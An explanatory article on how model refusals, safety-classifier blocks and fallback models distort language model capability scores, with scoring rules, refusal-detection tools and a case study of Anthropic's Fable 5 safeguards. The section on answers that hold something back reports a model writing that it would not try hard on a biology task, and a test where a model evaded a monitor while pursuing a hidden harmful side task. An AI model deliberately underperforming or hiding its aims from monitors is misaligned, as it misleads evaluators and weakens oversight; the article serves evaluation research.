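# How refusals and fallback prompts change language model capability scores

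## What does a capability evaluation measure, and what counts as a refusal?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do when it attempts a task. Developers use these tests to compare a new model with the last one, companies run them before buying, and governments use them to find out whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon. Evaluators do not always get an answer from large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to decline certain requests, and some developers also run separate safety systems that can stop a request before the model has answered it. The evaluator still has to record a result, and may enter a zero, leave a blank, try again, reword the question or use another model's answer. These choices can lead to different scores, which measure different things.

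### Benchmarks, items and scores

Most capability evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for grading the answers. For example, NIST, the US standards institute, analysed results from 22 models on three common benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items that the model gets right, so a model that answers 150 of 200 items correctly scores 75%.

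The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, distinguish a test item from the text given to the model. "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" are two wordings of one item. A model may do better on one wording than the other, or may refuse one and answer the other.

The harness is the software that sends items to the model, handles errors and retries, and passes the outputs to scoring. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends shared software over home-made code because it reduces mistakes and lets other people repeat the test. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is one such package.

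### The path of one item

An evaluation might include the textbook question "Which molecule on the surface of human airway cells does the influenza virus attach to?" The correct answer is sialic acid. The harness puts the question into a template, perhaps with an instruction to answer in a few words, and sends it to the developer's server through an API, the interface programs use to reach the model.

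A request can fail before the model receives the question. The server returns an error code if it has too much traffic, if the evaluator has sent too many requests in a minute, or if the request breaks a formatting rule.

A valid request then goes to an input classifier, a separate AI system that screens text for signs of misuse. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's documentation for programmers using its Claude models, a request stopped at this point returns an empty message with the stop reason "refusal" and, where one applies, a category such as "bio" or "cyber". The message has the status code 200, which web servers use for successful requests, so a harness that checks only for errors will miss the refusal.

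If the classifier lets the request pass, the model generates text that may contain the answer, a polite paragraph declining to give one, or a statement that the model does not know. An output classifier screens the text as the model generates it and can cut it off partway. Anthropic tells programmers to treat the partial text as incomplete and discard it.

Finally, the scorer, a program or a second language model, compares the output with "sialic acid". According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a page of the Inspect documentation, Inspect by default scores a refused item like any other, and the item typically gets zero. The refusal then looks like a wrong answer in the results, unless the evaluator searches the logs or sets Inspect to raise an error.

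A model working as an agent may search the web, open files and run code before it finishes one item, and the classifiers check it repeatedly along the way. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including search results and files. Text that the evaluator didn't write can therefore trigger a block, and one block near the end of a long task can make the model fail the whole item.

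### Capability, propensity and delivered performance

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. Evaluations of commercial models need a third quantity, delivered performance, which is the performance users get after the developer's classifiers, standing instructions and substitute models have taken effect.

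The difference between capability and propensity has a mathematical form. Item response theory, the statistics of exam questions, gives the chance that a test taker succeeds on an item as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, and a sets how steeply the chance rises as ability overtakes difficulty. More ability always helps. With a propensity, too much can hurt as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each item a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two such curves:

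P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band. Their full version also steepens the curve for narrow bands. They give the example of a system with strong communication skills that will probably do badly on persuasion tasks because its tendency to manipulate is weak.

Readiness to comply with requests fits this scheme. Extra readiness never lowers the score on a harmless biology item, so the formula needs no upper limit on readiness. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prove that the formula then becomes the ordinary capability formula. Right and wrong marks alone therefore cannot distinguish a model that knows little biology from one that tends to decline biology questions.

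Cognitive scientists have long known a version of this problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. Failing a test does not prove that the capacity is missing. For example, a child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs may still fail a test of that understanding because she did not follow the wording of the question.

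Harding and Sharadin define a model as able to do something if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They put the word in quotation marks because they make no claim that models have a will. A model counts as trying to add when adding is the best explanation of its output. They propose checking this by varying the prompt. If the model is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "+" becomes "plus". A stock refusal fails this check. "I can't help with questions about viruses" is the same response whether the question is about influenza or measles, so it doesn't count as an attempt at the biology. Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards outputs that are not attempts and judges ability on the rest.

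By that reasoning, a refusal is good evidence about propensity and delivered performance but weak evidence about capability. It may still be some evidence, since a model that declines a question might also have answered it wrongly, but the refusal alone doesn't show whether it would have. Discarding refusals is also a problem when few answers remain. Harding and Sharadin warn against confident claims about ability when a model tries only a narrow range of items, and if a model declines 90 questions out of 100, its answers to the other ten are rather little evidence of what it can do.

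A block by a classifier is different again, because it need not reflect any tendency of the model. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect content filter that catches every instance of some harmful output. The model keeps its general ability, which the filter masks, but the model and filter together lack it. Whether the filter counts as part of what is being tested is partly a matter of convention. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists a system's architecture, parameters and version as part of its identity, and puts the means of access, such as a raw API or an assistant interface, under the "operational context" of the test. An evaluation report that gives only a model's name does not specify that context.

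The purpose of the test determines which quantity matters. A hospital choosing a chatbot for its staff should care about delivered performance, which includes the effect of refusals. An agency that wants to know what thieves could do with a stolen copy of the model needs to measure capability, since thieves would not run the developer's classifiers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore asks evaluators to decide on their purpose first, and to record whether safeguards were on or off and why. It allows evaluators who want the upper bound of what a model can do to change the prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals. These changes are part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance.

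### Kinds of non-answer

An item can go unanswered, or only half answered, for reasons that have little to do with one another.

| Kind | What happens | A harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines for reasons of policy or safety. | Asked what influenza attaches to, the model writes that it cannot discuss how viruses infect cells. |
| Classifier block | A separate safety system stops the request or the output. | The influenza question brings back an empty message with the category "bio". |
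| Abstention | The model declines because it does not know or is unsure. | Asked for the population of a small village in 1911, the model replies that it has no reliable figure. |
| Declining a task as too long | The model turns the work down because of its size. | Asked to sort 400 receipts by date, the model replies that the list is too long and suggests a spreadsheet. |
| Partial compliance | The model answers but withholds or dilutes part of the content without openly refusing. | Asked how to make soap at home, the model describes moulds and scents and leaves out the quantity of lye. |
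| Technical error | A fault or a limit in the service prevents an answer. | The server has too much traffic and returns an error code. |

Abstention reflects a separate propensity. One of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' scales runs from prudence, or holding back when unsure, to "ultracrepidarianism", or giving opinions on things one does not know about. An abstention is also more direct evidence about capability than a refusal, because a model that reports not knowing the village's population quite possibly does not know it, while the model that declined to sort the receipts may well have been able to. Partial compliance is the hardest kind to notice because the output looks like an answer and may earn some marks.

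The field uses "refusal" more loosely than the table does. The International Network's glossary defines refusals as cases where models refuse "due to safeguards", which could include classifier blocks. Anthropic mostly uses the word for a stop by a classifier. One page of its documentation lists refusals written by the model separately, as ordinary text responses. However, its billing guide warns that both kinds can carry the stop reason "refusal", and that the category shows which classifier acted. To interpret a published refusal rate, readers need to know which events it counts.

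### Retry, fallback prompt and fallback model

If the model refuses the influenza question, the evaluator can record the refusal and move on, or try again in one of several ways.

A retry sends the same prompt to the same model. Language model output is partly random, so the second response can differ from the first, but according to Anthropic's documentation, a model that refuses a request once will usually refuse it again.

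A fallback prompt is a reworded version of the question, sent to the same model. An example is "For a first-year cell biology exam, name the molecule on airway cells to which influenza binds." Any answer still comes from the model under test, but other models in the comparison may never have received that prompt.

A fallback model is another model, often an older one from the same developer, that receives the original question after the tested model refuses it or a classifier blocks it. If the fallback model replies "sialic acid", the harness receives a correct answer, but that answer is evidence of the fallback model's knowledge of biology rather than the tested model's. Counting it towards the result produces a composite score, to which both models have contributed.

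The word "retry" also has more than one meaning. Anthropic uses it when a refused request goes to a different model, whereas Inspect's "retry_refusals" setting makes an agent ask the same model again.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Two Anthropic products from June 2026 provide an unusually clear example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model with the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners with safeguards lifted in some areas. Fable 5 was released generally, with extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, and frontier AI development. When a classifier triggered in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a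 notice. In the API, the request was blocked unless the programmer had turned on this fallback. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions on average, but a benchmark full of virology questions is not representative of an average session. In its own tests, Anthropic used Mythos 5 to measure the model's underlying capabilities and Fable 5 to measure what an ordinary user would experience. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 have kept this arrangement, though Anthropic now sends blocked biology requests to the newer Claude Opus 5.

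## How do evaluators tell a refusal from a failure?

A pass rate shows how often a model failed, but not why. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes an early study in which agents built on nine models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks. These are cybersecurity exercises where the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The study produced 6,390 transcripts, which works out at ten per model per task. Each transcript is the full record of one attempt, including the instructions, the model's messages, its use of tools and the results.

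One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several agents gave up on difficult tasks, and two used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although the instructions required one every turn. All of these look the same in a pass rate as a real attempt that didn't work.

To tell a refusal from a failure, evaluators can check the stop reason the API returns, search the text for stock refusal phrases, have a language model judge the transcript, or read the transcript themselves.

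### Stop reasons

The stop reason is the field in an API response that records why the output ended. When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request, Inspect records the stop reason as "content_filter". It also stores the details the API supplies: the main category (such as "cyber" or "bio"), all the categories that applied, and a human-readable explanation.

The category, which shows why the classifier stopped the model, is sometimes empty because some blocks fit no named policy area. The API also omits it when a fallback model answers the item, so evaluators can sort blocks by category only for responses that ended in a refusal.

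By default, Inspect does little with this information. It shows a running count of refusals at the bottom of the screen, according to UK AISI's *Eval Logs*, but it still scores the refused item, usually as zero. UK AISI gives evaluators who want more than a count two options:

- **`--log-refusals`** writes a warning in the log for each refusal. The scores stay the same.
- **`--fail-on-refusal`** turns a refusal into an error. The error message gives the model, its role in the test and the category.

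Inspect normally stops an evaluation at the first error, so using the second option alone ends the run at the first refusal. Adding `--no-fail-on-error` lets the run continue, and refused items appear as errors instead of wrong answers. If Inspect is also set to retry refused requests, the error appears only after the retries run out.

The error may still not reach Inspect if an evaluator connects it to agent software that someone else wrote, and that software catches errors and continues running. The option also applies to any model that does the grading, unless the evaluator exempts it. This is useful because a grader can refuse too, and the tested model could then lose marks for a correct answer about viruses that the grader refused to assess.

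The main weakness of stop reasons is that they may miss refusals written by the model itself. If a model replies "I'd prefer not to discuss how viruses enter cells", the API may record that the response ended normally.

### Stock phrases

A text search can catch some of these written refusals. UK AISI worked with the software developer Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, a free tool for analysing transcripts. Meridian Labs' *Examples*, part of the tool's documentation, includes a sample search for "too dangerous", "cannot", "I'm not able to" and "I can't".

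Such a search takes very little compute, but it wrongly flags more responses as refusals than a language model would. It matches "The program cannot open this file", although the agent is only reporting a fault. It also matches "this task cannot be solved", which is giving up, and "I cannot find a reliable population figure", which is an abstention. The search misses refusals that use other words or another language. One version of the sample code compares the text character by character, so "I can't" with a curly apostrophe doesn't match "I can't" with a straight one.

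### A language model as judge

A language model judge can take context into account. Meridian Labs' sample judge reads the transcript, decides whether the agent refused, and sorts its behaviour into four classes. In the examples below, a hypothetical agent has to find and repair a fault in a website's login page.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | The agent earnestly tries to solve the task. | It looks for the fault and repairs the wrong line of code. |
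| Partial refusal | The agent shows some refusal but makes meaningful progress. | It won't test whether the fault lets strangers in, but it writes a repair. |
| Indirect refusal | The agent avoids the task without openly refusing. | It writes general advice about choosing passwords. |
| Critical refusal | The agent keeps refusing and never attempts the task. | It repeats that it does not work on login systems. |

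The judge also writes a short explanation, so a person can check its reasoning. According to UK AISI's *Scanners*, evaluators can run a judge during the test or later on saved logs, and can use a different model as the judge from the one under test.

Meridian Labs suggests that some evaluators might save money by running the phrase search first and passing only the matches to the judge. Refusals that contain none of the listed phrases then never reach the judge, and indirect refusals are especially likely to be left out this way.

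Sensitive material, such as virology, may trigger a classifier again when a judge model reads the transcript. Inspect Scout's function for querying a judge therefore repeats the request up to three times by default if a content filter stops it, according to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*. If the judge still doesn't answer, the evaluator has no verdict on the kind of transcript where refusals are most likely.

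UK AISI's instructions include comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels. This comparison measures the share of real refusals that the judge catches, s, and the share of other transcripts that it wrongly flags, f. A joint paper by NIST, UK AISI and other evaluators likewise recommends designing and validating these tools in repeated rounds.

Both matter, because a judge that is usually right can still be misleading when refusals are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a refusal, and that the judge has s = 90% and f = 2%. It will flag 18 of the 20 refusals and about 20 of the other 980 transcripts. Roughly half of its flags are wrong, and the refusal rate looks like 3.8% when it is really 2%. An evaluator who knows s and f can correct the rate:

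true refusal rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f) = (0.0376 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.02.

This corrects the total but doesn't show which flags are wrong, so anyone who wants to rescore individual items still has to read them. The values of s and f also need to come from similar transcripts, because a judge that does well on short chemistry answers may do worse on long cybersecurity tasks.

### Human reading

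People can resolve many of the cases that confuse a judge, but they can't read every transcript. Many of the transcripts in UK AISI's cybersecurity study were as long as a novel. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests AI models, used language models to review its evaluations for cheating. NIST reports that the center had tested too many models on too many benchmarks for people to read every transcript.

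As a practical compromise, people can read the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the rest. The flagged transcripts show only the judge's false alarms, so the random sample is needed to find refusals it missed. If a person reads 300 unflagged transcripts and finds no refusals, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true share among unflagged transcripts is below about 1% (3 divided by 300). With 6,000 unflagged transcripts, the judge could still have missed up to 60 refusals.

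### Answers that hold something back

Partial compliance can be harder to detect than an open refusal because the response may leave something out without saying so, and only a reader who knows the subject would notice. For example, someone who has never made soap could read a soap recipe without lye and think it was complete.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is even harder to tell from a failure because the result can look like an ordinary mistake. A model that sandbags gives a worse answer than it could, perhaps because it has detected that it is being tested and that a high score would lead to new restrictions.

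Anthropic checked for both problems when it tested Claude Mythos 5. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, graded 2,440 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities (1,700 on biology, 500 on cybersecurity and 240 on AI research). It scored each one from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, including cases where Mythos 5 only considered these. It also gave a score for anything else that seemed concerning. Nine transcripts exceeded Anthropic's low thresholds, and a researcher reviewed the grader's responses on those.

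In six of the nine cases, the model considered refusing and then made a serious attempt. In another, it rejected a trick that would have unfairly improved its result. In the other two, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would not try too hard at the most harmful part of a biology task. This was unexpected because the biology tests used a helpful-only model, which is trained to comply with such requests.

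Anthropic could not tell, even after reading the reasoning, whether those two answers were any less helpful than usual. Doing better on the harmful part tends to make the rest of the answer worse, and models often make the same trade-off just to complete the task. The reasoning showed a motive for holding back but not that the motive had changed the result, and a reviewer who hadn't seen the reasoning would probably have noticed nothing odd.

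Reviewers therefore depend heavily on what models write down. In another test, Anthropic told Mythos 5 to carry out a harmful side task alongside an ordinary one, without making a second model that was monitoring it suspicious. When the monitor could read the reasoning, the rate of undetected success was close to zero, because Mythos 5 nearly always mentioned the side task there. The rate rose to 9.2% after Anthropic searched for instructions that would keep the side task out of the reasoning, and it was 14.4% when the monitor couldn't see the reasoning at all. Mythos 5 was told to hide the side task, so these results don't show that it tends to do so unprompted, but they do show that a clean transcript is weaker evidence of full effort than it may seem.

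A transcript can show that a model declined at the first step or that a broken tool stopped it, but evaluators need a new test to find out whether the model would otherwise have finished the task.

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

At launch, Claude Fable 5 had one restriction that none of these methods could reliably detect. This safeguard for frontier AI development applied to requests about building the most advanced language models, such as work on the systems that train them or on the design of AI chips. Unlike the model's other new classifiers, it did not at first produce a visible block or a visible switch to another model.

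*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original text of section 1.5 of the system card. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would limit how effective the answers were, without giving notice or switching to another model. Its methods included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran (steering vectors), and making small trained changes to its weights (parameter-efficient fine-tuning). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

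AI researchers objected strongly. Some opposed any limit on using the model for AI research, while others were mainly angry about the secrecy. Because of the secrecy, evaluators could not tell whether Fable 5 had failed a task or Anthropic had weakened its answer.

A weakened answer has no special stop reason or stock refusal phrase, so a judge reading the transcript would see a sincere attempt. Anthropic's system card says that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which an outside reader could easily have mistaken for a lack of ability. The low estimate of affected traffic also did little to reassure anyone running a benchmark on AI development.

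The remaining option would have been to run the same benchmark on an unrestricted copy of the model and compare the scores. Anthropic had such a copy, but most outside evaluators did not. Even with both versions, an evaluator would need about 1,600 independent attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 45% at the usual 5% significance level. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, came from 445 attempts.

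Hidden safeguards also make mistakes harder to correct, because users can't complain about a block they don't know about. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) notes that users' complaints about blocked harmless requests helped improve earlier classifiers.

By June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic had apologised and announced that it would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's statement, which also explained why the safeguard had been hidden. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, it said, which let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms. Anthropic now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users should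 be able to see which safeguards were in place, and why.

The concern about probing was reasonable. As the essay on silent safeguards explains, some automated attacks send many versions of a request and use each block to improve the next attempt. A slightly worse answer gives the attacker much less information than a block does. Unfortunately, it also tells an honest evaluator much less, and it is hard to see how Anthropic could have kept this information from attackers without keeping it from evaluators too.

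An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that the change might cause more false alarms for users while the company refined the classifiers. According to the system card's June 11 changelog, Anthropic now treats flagged requests the same way as those on cybersecurity and biology. In the API, a blocked request now comes back with a category, which Inspect's documentation lists as "frontier_llm", so evaluators can count these blocks like any others.

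Even someone who reads the output closely may need the notice to know that the model has changed. One commenter on the essay said that Anthropic's system had moved them to Claude Opus 4.8 while they were checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. They said the work was good enough that they would not have known without being told.

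## How should a refusal be scored?

Once an evaluator knows which items a model refused, they must still decide how to score them. Suppose two models take a 100-item test. Model A refuses 20 items and gets 72 of the other 80 right. Model B refuses none and gets 78 right. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, B scores higher, 78% to 72%. If the evaluator drops the refused items, A scores higher, 90% to 78%.

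### Four scoring rules

In the formulas below, P(…) is the share of items for which the statement in brackets is true. The letters have these meanings:

- **R**: the model refused the item, or a classifier blocked it.
- **Y**: the model's answer is correct, or would have been correct if the model had answered.
- **S**: a substitute model's answer to the item is correct.

The word "given" limits the share to one group of items, so P(Y given not R) is the share of answered items that the model got right.

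| Rule | Formula | What it measures | Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals as failures | P(not R and Y) | Correct answers as a share of all items | 72% |
| Refusals dropped | P(Y given not R) | Accuracy on the items the model answered | 90% |
| Worst-case bounds | From P(not R and Y) to P(not R and Y) + P(R) | The range of possible accuracy if the model had answered everything | 72% to 92% |
| Fallback | P(not R and Y) + P(R and S) | Accuracy of the model and its substitute together | 82%, if the substitute gets 10 of the 20 refused items right |

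Model B scores 78% under every rule because it refused nothing.

A capability evaluation is usually after P(Y), the accuracy the model would have had if it had attempted every item. This has two parts:

P(Y) = P(not R and Y) + P(R and Y).

For model A, the first part is 72%. Nobody has observed the second part, and each rule treats it differently. Counting refusals as failures amounts to assuming that A would have got none of the 20 refused items right. Dropping them amounts to assuming 18, because A got 90% of the others right. The bounds allow anything from 0 to 20, and the fallback rule uses the 10 that the substitute got right.

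The models would tie if A could have answered 6 of the 20 refused items correctly, and A would be ahead with 7 or more. The capability ranking therefore depends on whether A's accuracy on those items would have been above 30%, which the test didn't measure.

### Refusals as failures

Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) count every non-answer as wrong in *JMed48k*, a benchmark built from Japanese licensing exams for 11 health professions. This keeps the number of questions in the denominator the same for every model (9,905 for the text-only questions, for example). They score non-answers this way because a model could otherwise raise its apparent accuracy by declining difficult questions.

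Model B, for example, got 22 items wrong. If it had refused 10 of those instead, dropping refusals would have raised its score from 78% to 87% (78 out of 90) without any more correct answers. Counting refusals as failures would have kept its score at 78%.

This rule also comes closest to measuring delivered performance, because a user who receives a refusal has no answer. However, some products pass a refused question to another model, so a zero understates the performance their users get.

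The main objection to scoring a refusal as zero is that it mixes a model's refusal policy with its ability. The research group Epoch AI has found a similar problem with formatting. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with four options per question, it gives no points for an answer that isn't in the required form. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing. That score mostly reflects how the model formatted its answers rather than what it knew about science. Xun and colleagues' rule has the same weakness, since it also counts server errors and timeouts as wrong medical answers.

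If refusals are scored as zero, a score can also change when the model hasn't. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, points out that Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time, which makes any score measured with them on "a moving target". If a developer loosens a biology classifier, the biology score may rise even though the model's knowledge of biology is the same.

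Mistaking a refusal for inability is most serious in tests for dangerous knowledge, because an agency would then underestimate what someone could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

A refusal is the right answer to some questions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used four sets of questions to test models before and after training for a warmer tone. It counted refusals as correct on the disinformation questions and dropped them from the other three sets. This seems reasonable for a test of reliability, but the disinformation score then measures willingness to answer as well as knowledge.

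A simple improvement is to publish the refusal rate next to the score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does this for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Refused runs remain failures in the main score, and the refusal rate appears beside it. If p is the score and r is the refusal rate, readers can calculate two of the other results themselves:

score with refusals dropped = p / (1 − r)

upper bound = p + r.

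For model A, excluding refused runs gives 0.72 / 0.80 = 90%, and counting them as successes gives 0.72 + 0.20 = 92%. These calculations work for Cybench because only failed runs can count as refused. They don't work for BOTS v1, the defensive security benchmark in the same paper, because a run can include a refusal and still earn points on a later attempt.

### Refusals dropped

The argument for dropping refusals, which follows from Harding and Sharadin's procedure, is that a refusal is not an attempt and so shouldn't count as a failed one. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests AI agents on biosecurity risk assessment, calculates its pass rate only over runs that returned a valid decision. It reports refusals separately as a share of all runs, and distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the provider.

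The difficulty is that the answered items may not be representative of the whole test. The resulting error is

P(Y given not R) − P(Y) = P(R) × [P(Y given not R) − P(Y given R)].

The bias is the refusal rate multiplied by the gap in accuracy between answered and refused items. If model A would have got half of the refused items right, the bias is 0.20 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points, and the score of 90% should have been 82%. The bias is zero if A would have been as accurate on the refused items as it was on the answered ones.

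Statisticians have studied this problem for decades, mostly in surveys where some people don't reply. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to be missing. As van Buuren, in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, explains, Rubin's theory gives every data point some chance of being missing and sorts missing-data problems into three categories. Applied to a benchmark, they are:

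- **Missing completely at random.** Every item has the same chance of going unanswered, as when a faulty connection loses one request in fifty. Dropping the lost items makes the score less precise but doesn't bias it.
- **Missing at random.** The chance depends on something the evaluator has recorded, such as the subject. Within each subject, it has nothing to do with whether the model would have been right. The plain average may be biased, but the evaluator can correct it.
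- **Missing not at random.** Even within a subject, the chance depends on whether the model would have been right. For example, a model might refuse the most advanced virology questions, which are also the ones it would most often get wrong.

The correction for data missing at random is to calculate accuracy within each subject and then weight the subjects by their share of the full test. Suppose that model A's test has 50 physics items and 50 biology items, and that all 20 refusals are in biology. A gets 48 of the 50 physics items right (96%) and 24 of the 30 biology items it answers (80%). The corrected score is

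0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 80% = 88%.

This is lower than 90% because biology, A's weaker subject, again counts for half of the test. But if the refused biology items were harder than the answered ones, 88% is still too high, and we couldn't tell from A's answers.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) tests a statistical method on simulated benchmark results with missing entries. It places refusals in more than one category of missing data. It mentions safety refusals, along with slow connections and rate limits, as a cause of data missing completely at random. It also gives safety mechanisms as a reason for data missing not at random, which it simulates by hiding wrong answers.

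There is strong evidence that real models do not refuse questions completely at random. The biology software company LatchBio ran Claude Fable 5.1 on its full set of biology benchmarks, producing 10,552 transcripts. The model refused nearly all questions on pathogen biology, such as antimicrobial resistance. It also refused some work with less obvious risks, such as analysing how a person's genetic variants affect their response to drugs. It never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice.

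Weighting by subject cannot correct the score if a model refuses every question on pathogens, because the evaluator has no answered pathogen questions to give more weight to. LatchBio found it "quite difficult" to put a number on the difference in capability between Fable 5.1 and the older Claude Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 had answered fewer problems and those problems differed in difficulty. Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks on the TxBench-PP benchmark, so one more correct answer among those seven would raise its score on answered tasks by 14 percentage points.

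Refusals can also change the mix of correct labels among the items a model answers. *BioFirewall* (2026) had models screen 200 biological sequences, 100 of them stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the toxin stand-ins but only 18 of the harmless sequences. The 111 sequences it did screen were therefore 74% harmless. A program that labelled every sequence harmless would be 50% accurate on the full set and 74% accurate on those 111.

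*BioFirewall* avoids this problem by reporting separate error rates for toxins and harmless sequences, but each rate still covers only the sequences that the model screened. Dropping refusals could even lower the model's score, because the model might refuse a sequence that it has recognised as a toxin and would have classified correctly.

How refusals are scored matters much less when they are rare, because the bias can't be larger than the refusal rate. In the study of warm models, for example, the original Llama-70B refused 633 of the 14,000 prompts in a medical dataset, and the version trained to be warmer refused 50. Dropping these refusals means the two versions are scored on slightly different questions, but it can't have shifted the original model's score by more than about 4.5 points, or the warmer model's by more than about 0.4.

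### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator can report the range of possible scores instead of guessing how the model would have done on the items it refused. Horowitz and Manski (1995) explain the reasoning for surveys. When some people don't reply, researchers can't determine a statistic for the whole population without untestable assumptions about the missing replies, except in special cases, but they can still calculate a lower and an upper limit.

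The lecture slides *Partial Identification* illustrate this with houses. Suppose someone wants to know what share of houses would find a buyer, but only some owners put their houses on the market. At one extreme, none of the other houses would sell, and at the other, all of them would. The range between these limits is as wide as the share of houses that never went on the market. For a benchmark, the width is the refusal rate, so model A's 20 refusals give a range 20 points wide.

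Such bounds can settle a ranking if refusals are rare. If model A had refused only 5 items and still got 72 right, its range would have been 72% to 77%. Model B, at 78%, would then have been more accurate on this test no matter how A would have done on those five. With A's 20 refusals, B's score falls inside A's range, so the bounds don't show which model is more accurate.

The range is often too wide to be useful. Survey statisticians considered such bounds in the 1950s and gave them up for this reason. Fable 5.1's result on TxBench-PP would have a range 93 points wide, which is hardly better than having no test. The width can also depend on the harness. LatchBio found that on SpatialBench-Verified, another of its biology benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time with a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The range would therefore be more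 than 32 points wider with Pi.

Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, stresses that data alone are not enough and that inference always requires assumptions. Evaluators can add assumptions one at a time and see how much each one narrows the range. For model A, two assumptions seem fairly plausible:

- If the items are multiple choice with four options, A would do at least as well as random guessing on the refused ones. It would get at least 5 of the 20 right, which raises the lower limit to 77%.
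- If the refused items are no easier than the others, A would get at most 90% of them right. That is 18 of the 20, which reduces the upper limit to 90%.

The range is now 77% to 90%, which still includes B's 78%. But A would score below B only if its accuracy on the refused items were close to guessing, so an evaluator might reasonably rank A higher. Readers who reject either assumption can use the wider range. For example, someone who thinks A refuses items because it recognises them from its training on dangerous biology might not accept that the refused items are harder.

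The bounds cover only the uncertainty from refusals. A test of 100 items is also a small sample of the questions an evaluator could have asked. For a score of 72%, sampling error adds a margin of about 9 points either way at 95% confidence.

### Answers from a substitute

The fallback rule is suited to measuring how well a product works when it passes refused questions to another model. If model A's users would see the substitute's answers, 82% is a better measure of their experience than 72% or 90%.

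The 82% score is harder to defend as a measure of A's own capability because 10 of the correct answers came from another model. It can be a cautious estimate if A would have done at least as well as the substitute on the refused items. That assumption is often plausible when the substitute is an older model from the same developer, but the test provides no evidence for it.

Publishing two scores shows how much the substitutes contribute. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives results both with the substitutes' answers and with those tasks counted as failures. The difference is large on SRE Bench, where the score falls from 22.90% to 10.69%.

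### Artificial Analysis's written rules

Artificial Analysis, which runs a widely used ranking of models, combines several of these rules. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its software retries failed API requests up to 30 times, and staff review every question that fails all 30 times. The company doesn't publish results affected by persistent API failures. It accepts that a proprietary model's score may be lower if every available API for that model blocks a question, but describes this effect as "not material".

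That is probably true for most models, which have few blocked questions, but not for a model with strict classifiers if each block counted as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Artificial Analysis's run of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Scoring those as zero could have lowered the model's score by up to 9 points. Artificial Analysis instead used the answers of a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the blocks had a smaller effect.

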